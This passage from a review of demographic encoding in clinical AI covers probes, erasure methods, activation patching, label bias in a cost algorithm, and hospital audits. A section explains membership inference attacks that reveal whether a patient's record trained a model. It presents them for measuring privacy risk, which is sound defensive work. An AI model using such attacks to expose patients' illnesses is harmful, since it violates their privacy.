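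AUC is a blunt measure of whether a model uses race, so these figures do not establish that the models hardly use it. Suppose a model detects effusion with an AUC of 0.90, ignores race, and flags 83 percent of X-rays with effusion and 20 percent of those without it among both Black and White patients. In the Boston collection, effusion appears in 27 percent of White patients' X-rays and 16 percent of Black patients' X-rays. If the model learned to recognize race and used it in the statistically best way, it would lower every Black patient's score.

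With normally distributed scores, the sick and the healthy are √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.90), or 1.81, standard deviations apart. The best shift is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds of effusion, divided by that distance:

ln[(0.27/0.73) / (0.16/0.84)] / 1.81 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations

If a fifth of the X-rays come from Black patients, the shift raises the overall AUC by only 0.002. But at the same threshold, the model now flags 73 percent of Black patients' effusions instead of 83 percent, and 11 percent of their X-rays without effusions instead of 20 percent. Glocker and colleagues' multitask network had similar rates, 74 and 11 percent. A drop of 0.0015 in AUC can therefore accompany a serious effect on one group.

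Kim and colleagues also tested whether removal narrowed the gaps between groups, defining a gap as the difference between the AUCs calculated within each group. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered the AUC by 0.026 but left the gaps by sex and age unchanged on average. Removing race alone moved the racial gap from 0.071 to 0.070. This measure cannot detect the kind of use in the example, because lowering every Black patient's score by the same amount does not change the ranking within that group. The results do show that the models ranked patients about as well without a linear trace of race as with it.

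*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* measured error rates at a threshold and found that removing the encoded attributes did change them. Askari and Golnari erased the linear traces of sex, race and age together from two foundation models' representations of Stanford X-rays. They then trained small neural networks on the edited representations and measured how often the networks classified a sick patient as healthy. The table shows how far this error rate exceeded that of the largest age group, in percentage points.

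| Excess underdiagnosis | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

The classifiers evidently relied on information correlated with age. Some of this was probably a shortcut, in which they classified an X-ray as healthy because the patient was young. But erasing age also removes signs of disease that are more common in old people, and the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. Among patients aged 80 or over, the gap for BiomedCLIP changed from −2.7 to +3.5 points, so erasing age shifted some of the errors to the oldest patients.

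The evidence on race is weaker. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the margin of error included no change. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only slightly, from 10.6 to 9.6 points. The age results come from three training runs and one collection. In the second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, the initial gaps had a different pattern.

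Erasure was also incomplete. A nonlinear probe still recovered sex from RAD-DINO afterwards, with an AUC of 0.994. Kim and colleagues found the same with their method (AUCs of 0.97 for sex and 0.91 for race). A small neural network can use the remaining information, although a linear classifier cannot, so the encoding of race may still have contributed to the racial gap in RAD-DINO, even though erasure left that gap unchanged.

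Both teams trained new classifiers after altering the representation. A new classifier may recover the lost information from other features, so a null result shows only that the model does not need the attribute's linear trace. The original classifier may still have used it, and keeping that classifier unchanged would test this more directly.

### Membership leakage is a separate problem

Askari and Golnari mainly asked whether encoding demographics also endangers privacy. In a *membership inference attack*, someone with access to a model tries to find out whether a particular patient's data was used to train it. This can reveal an illness. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* gives the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, where anyone whose record was in the training data has cancer.

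The attack exploits the fact that models tend to fit the patients they were trained on more closely than new ones. To measure the risk, Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. For each X-ray, they compared the average score for the correct labels among classifiers that had trained on it (μ_in) and those that had not (μ_out), allowing for the variance of each:

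AUC of the attack = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

At 0.5, the attacker learns nothing.

Erasing demographic information did not reduce this leakage. For small neural networks trained on RAD-DINO's features, the attack's overall AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 afterwards. In the Stanford data, how strongly a model encoded a patient's sex, race or age was almost uncorrelated with how exposed that patient was, with all 72 correlations within 0.035 of zero.

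Leakage depended instead on how the team trained the classifier. Using a linear classifier on the same features lowered the attack's AUC to 0.694, as did stopping the neural network's training after 5 passes through the data instead of 30. Neither change reduced diagnostic accuracy much. The most exposed patients had unusual X-rays or many findings, which makes sense because a model can memorize an unusual patient from any group. A hospital should therefore not expect removing race from a representation to protect its patients from this attack.

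### Changing the attribute inside a language model

*Activation patching* tests more directly whether a model uses an attribute, because researchers change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it runs and leave its weights alone. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied it to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved its activations at the word "Male". They then asked it to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis and, at the name of the disease, replaced the activations in one middle layer with the saved ones.

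Without the inserted activations, 94 percent of the invented patients were women. When the team at least doubled the strength of the activations, all the patients were men, and the text remained fluent. Activations saved from the word "prostate" had the same effect, although that prompt did not mention sex. Outside medicine, they also made the model switch from female pronouns in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nursing.

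Race was harder to change than sex. Both early and middle layers influenced it, and patching one layer had a limited effect. Patching several neighboring layers at once worked better but did not give every invented patient the intended race. Information about race appears to be more spread out than information about sex, at least in this model.

To test clinical judgement, Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with female activations inserted than with male ones. The difference between Black and White activations was 8.25 points. Both differences varied considerably with the wording of the question (standard deviations of 2.2 and 5.8 points). Inserted activations also changed how high the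 model ranked the correct diagnosis, but the team tried only one case for sex and one for race.

These results show that the model's answers depend on the activations that represent sex and race, but not that an ordinary note, with no mention of race, produces those activations strongly enough to affect the answers. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) comes closer to showing this. Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoders on two of Google's Gemma-2 models, which read discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race, but a single feature that responds to "African American" distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The feature also responded to gunshot wounds, incarceration and cocaine.

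When the researchers strengthened that feature, the share of answers predicting that a patient might become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The researchers favored feature strengths that produced more "yes" answers, so the size of the effect is partly a result of their method. Strong artificial changes to a feature may also take the model outside its normal range. But the direction of the effect is worrying. It is also worrying that none of the models' written explanations mentioned race, because a doctor reading them would have had no sign of its influence.

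A complementary test is to delete the feature. When the smaller model generated fictional patients with cocaine abuse, deletion reduced the share who were Black from 88 to 46 percent. Deletion was less effective in more realistic tasks based on patient notes.

### Which tests exist for hospital records

The table orders the designs from the weakest evidence of use to the strongest.

| Test | What a positive result supports | Main remaining doubt |
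|---|---|---|
| Probe | The attribute is recoverable | The model may ignore it |
| Error rates in resampled groups | The model treats comparable groups differently | Labels or unmeasured illness may be the cause |
| Correlation across models | Encoding and unfairness go together | Something else may drive both |
| Varying the encoding in training | Stronger encoding changes fairness | Training changes the rest of the network too |
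| Removal, then a new classifier | Predictions need the attribute's trace | Removal takes related medical information with it |
| Changing activations, same weights | The trace changes this model's output | The change may be larger than any that occurs naturally |

The simplest test is to change the attribute in the input and see whether the output changes. Soetan (2026) did this in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* by swapping words for race and gender in sentences from hospital notes. A blinded model does not receive the attribute as an input, so researchers have to test its internal representation instead.

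Most of the evidence for networks that process structured records comes from the kinds of tests at the top of the table, namely the probes of Liao and colleagues and of Thakur and colleagues, and Sainsbury and colleagues' comparison of accuracy between racial groups. Liao and colleagues also tested the attributes as extra inputs, but that result is as ambiguous as Glocker and colleagues' multitask result. Other researchers have trained record models to hide an attribute, mainly to make the models fairer or more private, as a later section describes. Nobody appears to have published a test that changes the race information inside a frozen record network while leaving the final layer unchanged.

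Such a test would take little computation for the networks that Liao and colleagues trained. The final layer is linear, so moving the 512 numbers that represent a patient by **δ** changes the gap between her scores for death and survival by exactly **w** · **δ**, where **w** is the difference between the weights for the two outcomes. The 71-year-old woman with pneumonia had a survival score 2.2 higher than her death score. If moving her representation from the White average toward the Black average narrowed that gap by 0.3, her predicted risk of death would rise from 10 to 13 percent. Moving her representation the same distance in random directions would show whether a change of that size was unusual.

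A nonzero result would still need interpretation, because the average difference between Black and White patients includes differences in age and kidney disease, which should affect the prediction. Researchers would have to compute **δ** from patients matched on such characteristics, as Velichkovska and colleagues did for vital signs.

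## How a blinded model can repeat biased decisions

Developers often train clinical models to predict doctors' decisions, such as whether to admit a patient, order a test or prescribe a painkiller. If those decisions depended on race, a model that is never given race can still learn part of that dependence, because its inputs partly reveal race.

### How much of a disparity gets through

Suppose that among patients in equal pain, doctors gave a strong painkiller to 80 percent of White patients and 70 percent of Black patients. Let *T* be 1 if a patient received the drug and 0 otherwise, and let *x* be the blinded inputs. A model trained to predict *T* approaches E[T | x], the share of patients with inputs *x* who received the drug. This share is an average of the rates in each racial group *a*, weighted by the probability that a patient with those inputs belongs to the group:

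E[T | x] = Σₐ P(a | x) E[T | x, a]

If the rate among White patients is *r* and the disparity is Δ whatever the inputs, this becomes

E[T | x] = r − Δ · P(Black | x)

In the example, *r* is 0.8 and Δ is 0.1. A patient whose inputs suggest a 90 percent chance of being Black gets a prediction of 71 percent, and a patient with a 10 percent chance gets 79 percent. A White patient whose record resembles those of Black patients also gets the lower prediction.

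Averaging the predictions within each group gives the gap between the groups:

gap = Δ · S

The separation *S* is the average of P(Black | x) among Black patients minus its average among White patients. It is 0 if the inputs reveal nothing about race and 1 if they reveal it completely. The table converts an AUC for race into *S*, assuming normally distributed scores with the same spread in each group, as in the earlier examples.

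| AUC for race | S, equal groups | S, one patient in ten Black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Velichkovska and colleagues predicted race from vital signs with an AUC of 0.74. Even with those vital signs, a blinded model would repeat about 17 percent of a racial disparity in the decisions it was trained on, if the groups were equal in size.

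Blinding does help here, because a model that received race would reproduce the full 10-point gap. At an AUC of 0.83 in a hospital where one patient in ten is Black, the gap shrinks to 2 points, with an average prediction of 77 percent for Black patients and 79 percent for White patients. Black patients would therefore fare better under the model than they did under the doctors.

However, these figures apply to predicted probabilities, and the disparity can be very different when a hospital acts on a cutoff. Every prediction in the example lies between 70 and 80 percent. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the model recommends the drug for everyone and the disparity disappears. With a cutoff of 75 percent, it recommends the drug only for patients whose inputs suggest that they are more likely to be White than Black. At an AUC of 0.83 and with groups of equal size, it recommends the drug for 75 percent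 of White patients and 25 percent of Black patients, so the disparity grows from 10 points to 50. Real predictions also vary with medical need, which would usually make both results less extreme.

### Nursing notes without racial terms

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested blinding on free text in *Write It Like You See It*. They collected 668,768 nursing notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III and 3,554,802 notes on 29,807 patients at Columbia University's medical center. All the patients had reported their race as Black or White. They deleted the words "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from the notes. At Columbia they also deleted area codes and the names of neighborhoods and hospitals that suggested a patient's race.

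The researchers then trained classifiers to predict race from the remaining text. The best one combined logistic regression with decision trees and used the words in a patient's notes but not their order. Its AUC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Within groups of patients who shared a diagnosis of diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic lung disease or obesity, the AUC still ranged from 0.76 to 0.82, so differences in how common these illnesses are cannot explain the result.

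The most predictive words came from several parts of a patient's life and care.

| Kind of word | Predicts Black | Predicts White |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | Mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), pale |
| Illness | sickle, asthma, hypertension | hypothyroidism |
| Personal life | Baptist, Bible, members (as in "family members") | Russian, kosher, husband |

The word "Mongolian" had by far the largest weight for Black patients in Boston. It presumably comes from "Mongolian spot", an old name for a bluish birthmark common in babies with darker skin, and a fifth of the Boston patients were infants. A stricter redaction would have removed the word, but the AUC in Boston was still 0.73 after the team deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race. By the table above, this deletion halves *S* in equal groups, from 0.33 to 0.16. It also removes words such as "asthma" and "bruising" that a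 doctor would want a model to use.

The words about illness mostly reflect real differences in disease rates, but those about skin are more troubling. Nurses should note paleness, redness and bruising in every patient, and there is no medical reason for bruises to be rarer in Black patients. Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses sometimes miss these signs on dark skin, which is dangerous in intensive care because patients who cannot move are prone to pressure injuries. They could not confirm this because the notes were their only evidence of the patients' skin.

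The notes also differed in how nurses wrote about people. Among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64 percent of White patients and 50 percent of Black patients, while "family members" appeared for 14 percent of White patients and 22 percent of Black patients. Nurses at Columbia described about 1.2 percent of Black patients and 0.5 percent of White patients as "demanding". In the Boston notes, "difficult" also predicted that a patient was Black, but part of the difference came from the phrase "difficult stick", which means that a nurse had trouble getting a needle into a vein.

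Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten Boston patients, five Black and five White, from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54 percent of the time. They were right 70 percent of the time for White patients but only 37 percent for Black patients, probably because they guessed "White" when unsure. They called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. When they reported having "some idea", they were right 40 percent of the time, though this figure comes from only 43 answers.

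This suggests that a doctor who reviews a model's inputs would not notice that they reveal race. It is weaker evidence that the model outperforms doctors, because the model itself would have scored about 50 percent on the ten notes the team chose. It had classified four correctly and four incorrectly, and its predictions for the other two were uncertain. The best classifiers also used all of a patient's notes, about 24 per patient in Boston, while the physicians judged each patient from one note.

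### A simulated treatment gap

Adam and colleagues combined real notes with an invented treatment to test whether a model would use this information. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data and randomly gave half of them a fictitious condition that called for treatment. They then assigned the treatment to a larger share of eligible White patients than eligible Black patients, for example 80 percent versus 70 percent. They trained a logistic regression to predict the treatment from the redacted notes and the condition, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each disparity, from 10 to 50 percentage points.

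A disparity of 10 points in the training data led to a gap of 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a disparity of 30 points led to a gap of nearly 10. Both results imply a separation *S* of about 0.3, which is close to what the formula predicts. In equal groups, the best classifier's AUC of 0.83 corresponds to an *S* of 0.33, and the AUC of 0.78 from logistic regression alone corresponds to 0.24. The formula therefore predicts a gap of 7 to 10 points for a disparity of 30 points. The match is only approximate because both AUCs come from the full Boston cohort, which includes infants and far more White than Black patients.

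The check also depends on whether the 3 points refer to eligible patients or to everyone, which Adam and colleagues do not specify. If they refer to everyone, the disparity in the training data was only 5 points, because half the patients were ineligible. *S* would then have to be 0.6, which requires an AUC of about 0.94. It is much more plausible that the 3 points refer to eligible patients.

The other is whether a "recommendation" was a predicted probability or a yes-or-no answer. The steady growth of the gap fits probabilities. With a cutoff of 50 percent, a perfectly fitted model would have recommended treatment for every eligible patient in the 80-and-70 example, leaving no gap. But the team's model was not perfectly fitted. It was trained on about 3,200 patients with 54,432 words as possible predictors, so its predictions must have varied much more widely than the true rates. With so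 much noise, yes-or-no answers could also produce a steadily growing gap.

The experiment shows that redacted notes contain enough information about race for a model to reproduce a disparity, but not how often this happens in practice. Because the researchers assigned the condition at random, the notes contained no information about who needed treatment, and race was the only useful pattern the model could learn from them. Real notes describe pain, and a model that predicts painkillers would rely mostly on those descriptions. Real disparities are also unlikely to be the same for every patient. If the Black patients whom doctors undertreat are mainly those with sickle cell disease, the gap is largest where race is easiest to infer from the notes, and the model reproduces more of it than Δ · S suggests. If White and Black patients receive different care because they go to different hospitals,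 the disparity may not appear in the training data from any one hospital.

### Models trained on real decisions

With real decisions, nobody knows which patients should have received the treatment. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) trained a decision-tree model to predict whether doctors in an emergency department would admit a child. The model reached an AUC of 0.921 using information from the start of the visit. The researchers calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input. A non-urgent triage score lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, and an emergent score raised it more for White children.

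One would expect this from a model that had learned a racial disparity, but there is also an innocent explanation. In a decision-tree model, the contribution of one input depends on the others, so the same triage score can contribute differently to the predictions for two children because their temperatures differ.

Another approach is to train a model with and without race, as *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* did with MIMIC-IV. Race changed the predictions, and the researchers warn that including it could lower the predicted chance of admission for some groups. But by the formula, the model with race reproduces a gap of Δ and the blinded model a gap of Δ · S, so the comparison shows only the difference, Δ(1 − S). If the other inputs revealed race perfectly, adding race would change nothing, even though the blinded model would reproduce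 the entire gap. A small effect of adding race therefore doesn't show that a blinded model is fair.

Blinding can also fail when one program passes its results to another. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) examined systems in which several language-model agents assess a patient and an aggregator combines their answers. Masking words for race in those answers before they reached the aggregator did not remove the racial disparity, because the agents' ordinary clinical outputs already reflected it. In 22 of 25 comparisons across models and types of decision, the decisions gave the Black version of a patient more testing, imaging, admission or pain relief. None of the nearly 2,000 written explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race.

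### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known case of a blinded medical algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients has a different cause. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that helps US health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this kind are used on roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The program used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

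The researchers obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its support program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same scores. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cutoff. That share rose to 46.5 percent in a simulation where the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill.

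The algorithm's developers trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care.

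This error is called *label bias*. The model learns to predict something other than what its users care about, and the difference between the two is larger for one group than another. To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent |
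|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, though the group accounted for somewhat less of the total cost than before. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

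The hospital's doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, selecting at random would have given 18.3 percent, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

Even the count of chronic illnesses is an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in health may be larger than the researchers found.

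### Inferred race or a badly chosen label

Adam and colleagues cite the cost algorithm as a model that inferred race from other attributes. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test whether it did, and the algorithm could have produced the same result without inferring race at all. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one has trouble getting to appointments, so her care cost $3,000 last year while the other's cost $5,000. Her care will probably cost less next year too, and a model can predict this from last year's bill, whatever her race. If Black patients face such obstacles more often, they will get lower scores on average than equally sick White patients. In terms of the formula, cost depends on *x* but not on race once *x* is known, so Δ is zero and it makes no difference how well the inputs reveal race.

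Inferred race may still have contributed. If Black patients cost less than White patients with the same claims history, a cost model would lower its predictions for histories typical of Black patients. The costs that Obermeyer and colleagues report do not show whether this happened. A blinded model that captured only part of such a difference would overestimate Black patients' costs, yet Black patients cost 3 to 4 percent more than White patients with similar scores. Either Black and White patients with the same claims history cost about the same, or the histories indicated race well enough for the model to adjust fully for the difference.

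The two causes need different remedies. If a model copies a racial disparity in doctors' decisions, hiding race more thoroughly reduces what it can copy. If the model is trained to predict cost, hiding race could make matters worse. If its scores were unrelated to race, Black patients would make up about 12 percent of those above the cutoff, the same as their share of the whole sample. The biased algorithm already put their share at 17.7 percent, because it recognized some of their additional illness. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that developers can fix this kind of bias by changing the label, without removing the correlation between the inputs and race.

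The two causes can overlap. A label such as "received a painkiller" both records a past decision that may depend on race and is a poor measure of who was in pain. Replacing it with a good measure of pain would solve both problems, but hospitals rarely have one.

### Audits of deployed models

Recent audits of deployed models mostly compare accuracy or error rates between groups, which cannot distinguish the effects of inferred race from those of a biased label. In the largest, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the current version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a major supplier of health-record software. They report that 731 US hospitals use this version. Across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, its AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.92. They also reported the rate of sepsis, the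 typical score and the AUC for each racial group, and found that performance was closely related to the rate of sepsis.

This study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's SOFA score rose by two points or more. If doctors missed an infection and the model predicted no sepsis, the prediction was therefore scored as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis was 1.6 to 2.2 times as high among White patients as among Black patients at every site. Differences in age or in reasons for coming to the hospital could explain this, but so could less testing of Black patients, and comparing AUCs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

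Error rates have the same limitation. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* describes how New York City's public hospital system audited two models in its health records, one for emergency asthma visits and one for unplanned readmissions. The auditors compared false negative rates by race, sex, language and insurance. They found the largest differences by race for asthma and by insurance for readmission, and adjusted the models' cutoffs to reduce these gaps. But both labels record only whether a patient came to a hospital. If the asthma model predicts no visit for someone who then has a severe attack at home and doesn't seek care, the prediction counts as correct.

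Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) audited a hospital's early-warning model, examining care processes and outcomes as well as predictions. HealthManagement.org's *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* recommends evaluating all three together, and notes that documentation of patients' goals for their care improved in one underserved group. Such evaluations help establish whether a model benefits patients, but not why its scores differ between groups.

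Many US hospitals that use AI or predictive models have not tested them for bias. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 44 percent had done so, while 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own data.

Some researchers have developed tests for the cause of a disparity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* revisited the cost problem using AEquity, a measure that compares how easily a model learns a label in each racial group. The researchers applied it to a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black, and compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels. The method can help a developer choose a better label before training, but it does not measure how much a finished model relies on inferred race.

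Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tried to separate the two causes using synthetic patients, for whom they knew the right answer. Their test shifts the inputs suspected of being proxies toward the average of a reference group and measures how the predictions change. It identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases. But when the researchers gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was responsible, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. This is a serious weakness for hospital records, because nobody has a complete list of the proxies for race they contain.

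Nobody appears to have published an audit of a deployed record model that can distinguish bias caused by inferred race from bias caused by a badly chosen label. Based on the formula, such an audit could work without a list of proxies. An auditor would obtain *S* by training a classifier to predict race from all the model's inputs, and estimate Δ by retraining the model with race as an additional input. Their product is the gap that inferred race could account for. The auditor would then take patients with equal model scores and compare them on a separate measure of need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic illnesses and laboratory values.

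The estimate of Δ would be uncertain because it would include any real medical difference that the inputs miss. The auditor would also need the training data and labels, which hospitals that buy commercial models often lack. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the bias only because they had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training label.

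## Attempts to remove the attribute from the representation

A blinded model repeats a disparity in its training labels only in proportion to *S*, how much its inputs reveal about group membership. A developer who can't correct the biased labels can still try to lower *S*. *Erasure* means altering a representation so that a given kind of probe can no longer predict the attribute from it. Developers can train a network to keep the attribute out of its features, subtract information about the attribute from a trained network's features, or move that information into a separate part of the representation and discard that part.

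### Training against an adversary

In *adversarial training*, a small classifier called the adversary learns to predict the attribute from the representation *h(x)* while the main network trains. The layers that compute *h(x)*, called the encoder, learn both to predict the medical outcome and to make the adversary fail.

The usual tool is the *gradient reversal layer* from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Its purpose there was to hide which collection an example came from, but it can hide sex or race in the same way. Each training step works as follows:

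1. The encoder computes *h(x)*. One branch of the network predicts the outcome from it, and the other passes it through the reversal layer to the adversary. In this direction the layer changes nothing.
2. Training calculates how each weight affects the two penalties, L_task for the outcome and L_adv for the attribute. The adversary's weights change so as to lower L_adv.
3. On the way back to the encoder, the reversal layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The encoder's weights therefore change so as to lower L_task and raise L_adv.

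The two parts of the network thus have conflicting objectives:

Encoder: minimize L_task − λ L_adv

Adversary: minimize L_adv

Suppose a high value of one of the 512 numbers suggests that the patient is a woman. For the 71-year-old with pneumonia, raising that number by 0.1 would lower the adversary's penalty by 0.05. Without the reversal, training would push the number up. With λ = 0.2, it pushes the number down instead, a fifth as hard. If the number also helps to predict death, L_task pushes the other way, and whether the number rises or falls depends on λ.

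*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the goal as a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own weights. Training often fails to converge to that point. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call adversarial methods notoriously hard to train and cite earlier experiments in which the attribute seemed hidden, but new classifiers with the same design as the adversary could often recover it. The adversary's failure to recover the attribute is therefore poor evidence that it has been removed, and researchers need to train a new probe afterwards.

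### An adversary in a clinical language model

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested gradient reversal on a language model that summarizes hospital stays. They adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to read MIMIC-IV discharge notes and write the section on the course of the stay. The prompt did not include the patient's race field. They attached the adversary to one vector, the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. A hospital might store this vector for search or monitoring.

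They then trained new probes to assign each patient to one of five recorded race categories. All five were equally common in the test set of 2,500 stays, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. ROUGE-L measures how closely the summaries match the human-written ones, so higher is better.

| Training | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary, 2,000 steps | 0.230 | 0.219 | 14.90 |
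| λ = 0.02, 1,200 steps | 0.203 | 0.206 | 14.54 |
| λ = 0.02, 2,000 steps | 0.227 | 0.228 | 14.34 |
| λ = 0.50, 2,000 steps | 0.228 | 0.225 | 7.24 |

After 1,200 steps, recovery of race was close to chance, and the summaries were nearly as good as without the adversary. But race was already hard to recover from the untreated vector, and the confidence intervals for 0.230 and 0.203 overlap slightly. After 800 more steps, race was about as recoverable as without the adversary. A stronger adversary did not prevent this, and it halved the ROUGE-L score. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing saved versions of the model on held-out patients and choosing among them, instead of using the last one by default.

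Race remained much easier to recover from another vector, the average of the model's states over all the tokens in the prompt. A linear probe on this average reached about 0.32 in the model whose last-token vector was near chance. When the researchers applied the adversary to the average itself, the best result was still 0.308. They suggest that the average combines clues from throughout the note.

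A classifier could also still predict race from the summaries, with an accuracy of 0.299, compared with 0.298 for summaries written by hospital staff and 0.306 for those from the unadapted model. A transformer draws on the states of all the earlier tokens to generate each new word, so information about race can bypass the treated last-token vector. In the mortality networks that Liao and colleagues trained, by contrast, the final layer receives only the representation, so a successful erasure there would also affect the prediction.

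Telling the model to be neutral did not work either. With this instruction, a linear probe on the last-token vector reached 0.234, and 46 percent of the summaries contained general terms such as "race" or "racial identity", mostly because the instruction had introduced them.

### Subtracting the linear trace

Linear erasure edits the features of a finished network. Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe with weights **w** to predict the attribute. It then removes the part of each representation that lies along **w**:

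**h′** = **h** − (**w** · **h** / |**w**|²) **w**

For example, if **h** = (3, 1) and **w** = (0.6, 0.8), then **w** · **h** is 2.6 and **h′** is (1.44, −1.08). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every patient, so the probe can't distinguish between groups. A new probe may find another direction, so the method trains one on the edited features, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing.

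Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent.

Repeating the projection turned out to be largely unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, along the difference **δ** between the two groups' averages, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds and disturbed the other information less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why with a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, all groups have the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so groups with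 equal averages get the same average score. With any convex penalty, including the usual ones, replacing each patient's score with their group's average can't raise the average penalty. When the groups' averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same score, so the original classifier can't do better than a constant guess.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least. It rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the groups, and reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the whole procedure reduces to

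**h′** = **h** − c(**h**) **δ**, where c(**h**) = **δ**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**h** − **μ**) / **δ**ᵀΣ⁻¹**δ**

Here **μ** is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. c(**h**) measures how much a patient's features resemble those of one group rather than the other. Its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so subtracting c(**h**) **δ** makes their average features equal. A hospital needs race labels to calculate **δ** but not to edit a new patient's features, whereas the regression method that Kim and colleagues used on chest X-rays needs every patient's attribute.

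After LEACE, any linear final layer gives the two groups the same average score, at least among the patients used to fit the eraser. The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers, as the chest X-ray erasure study found.

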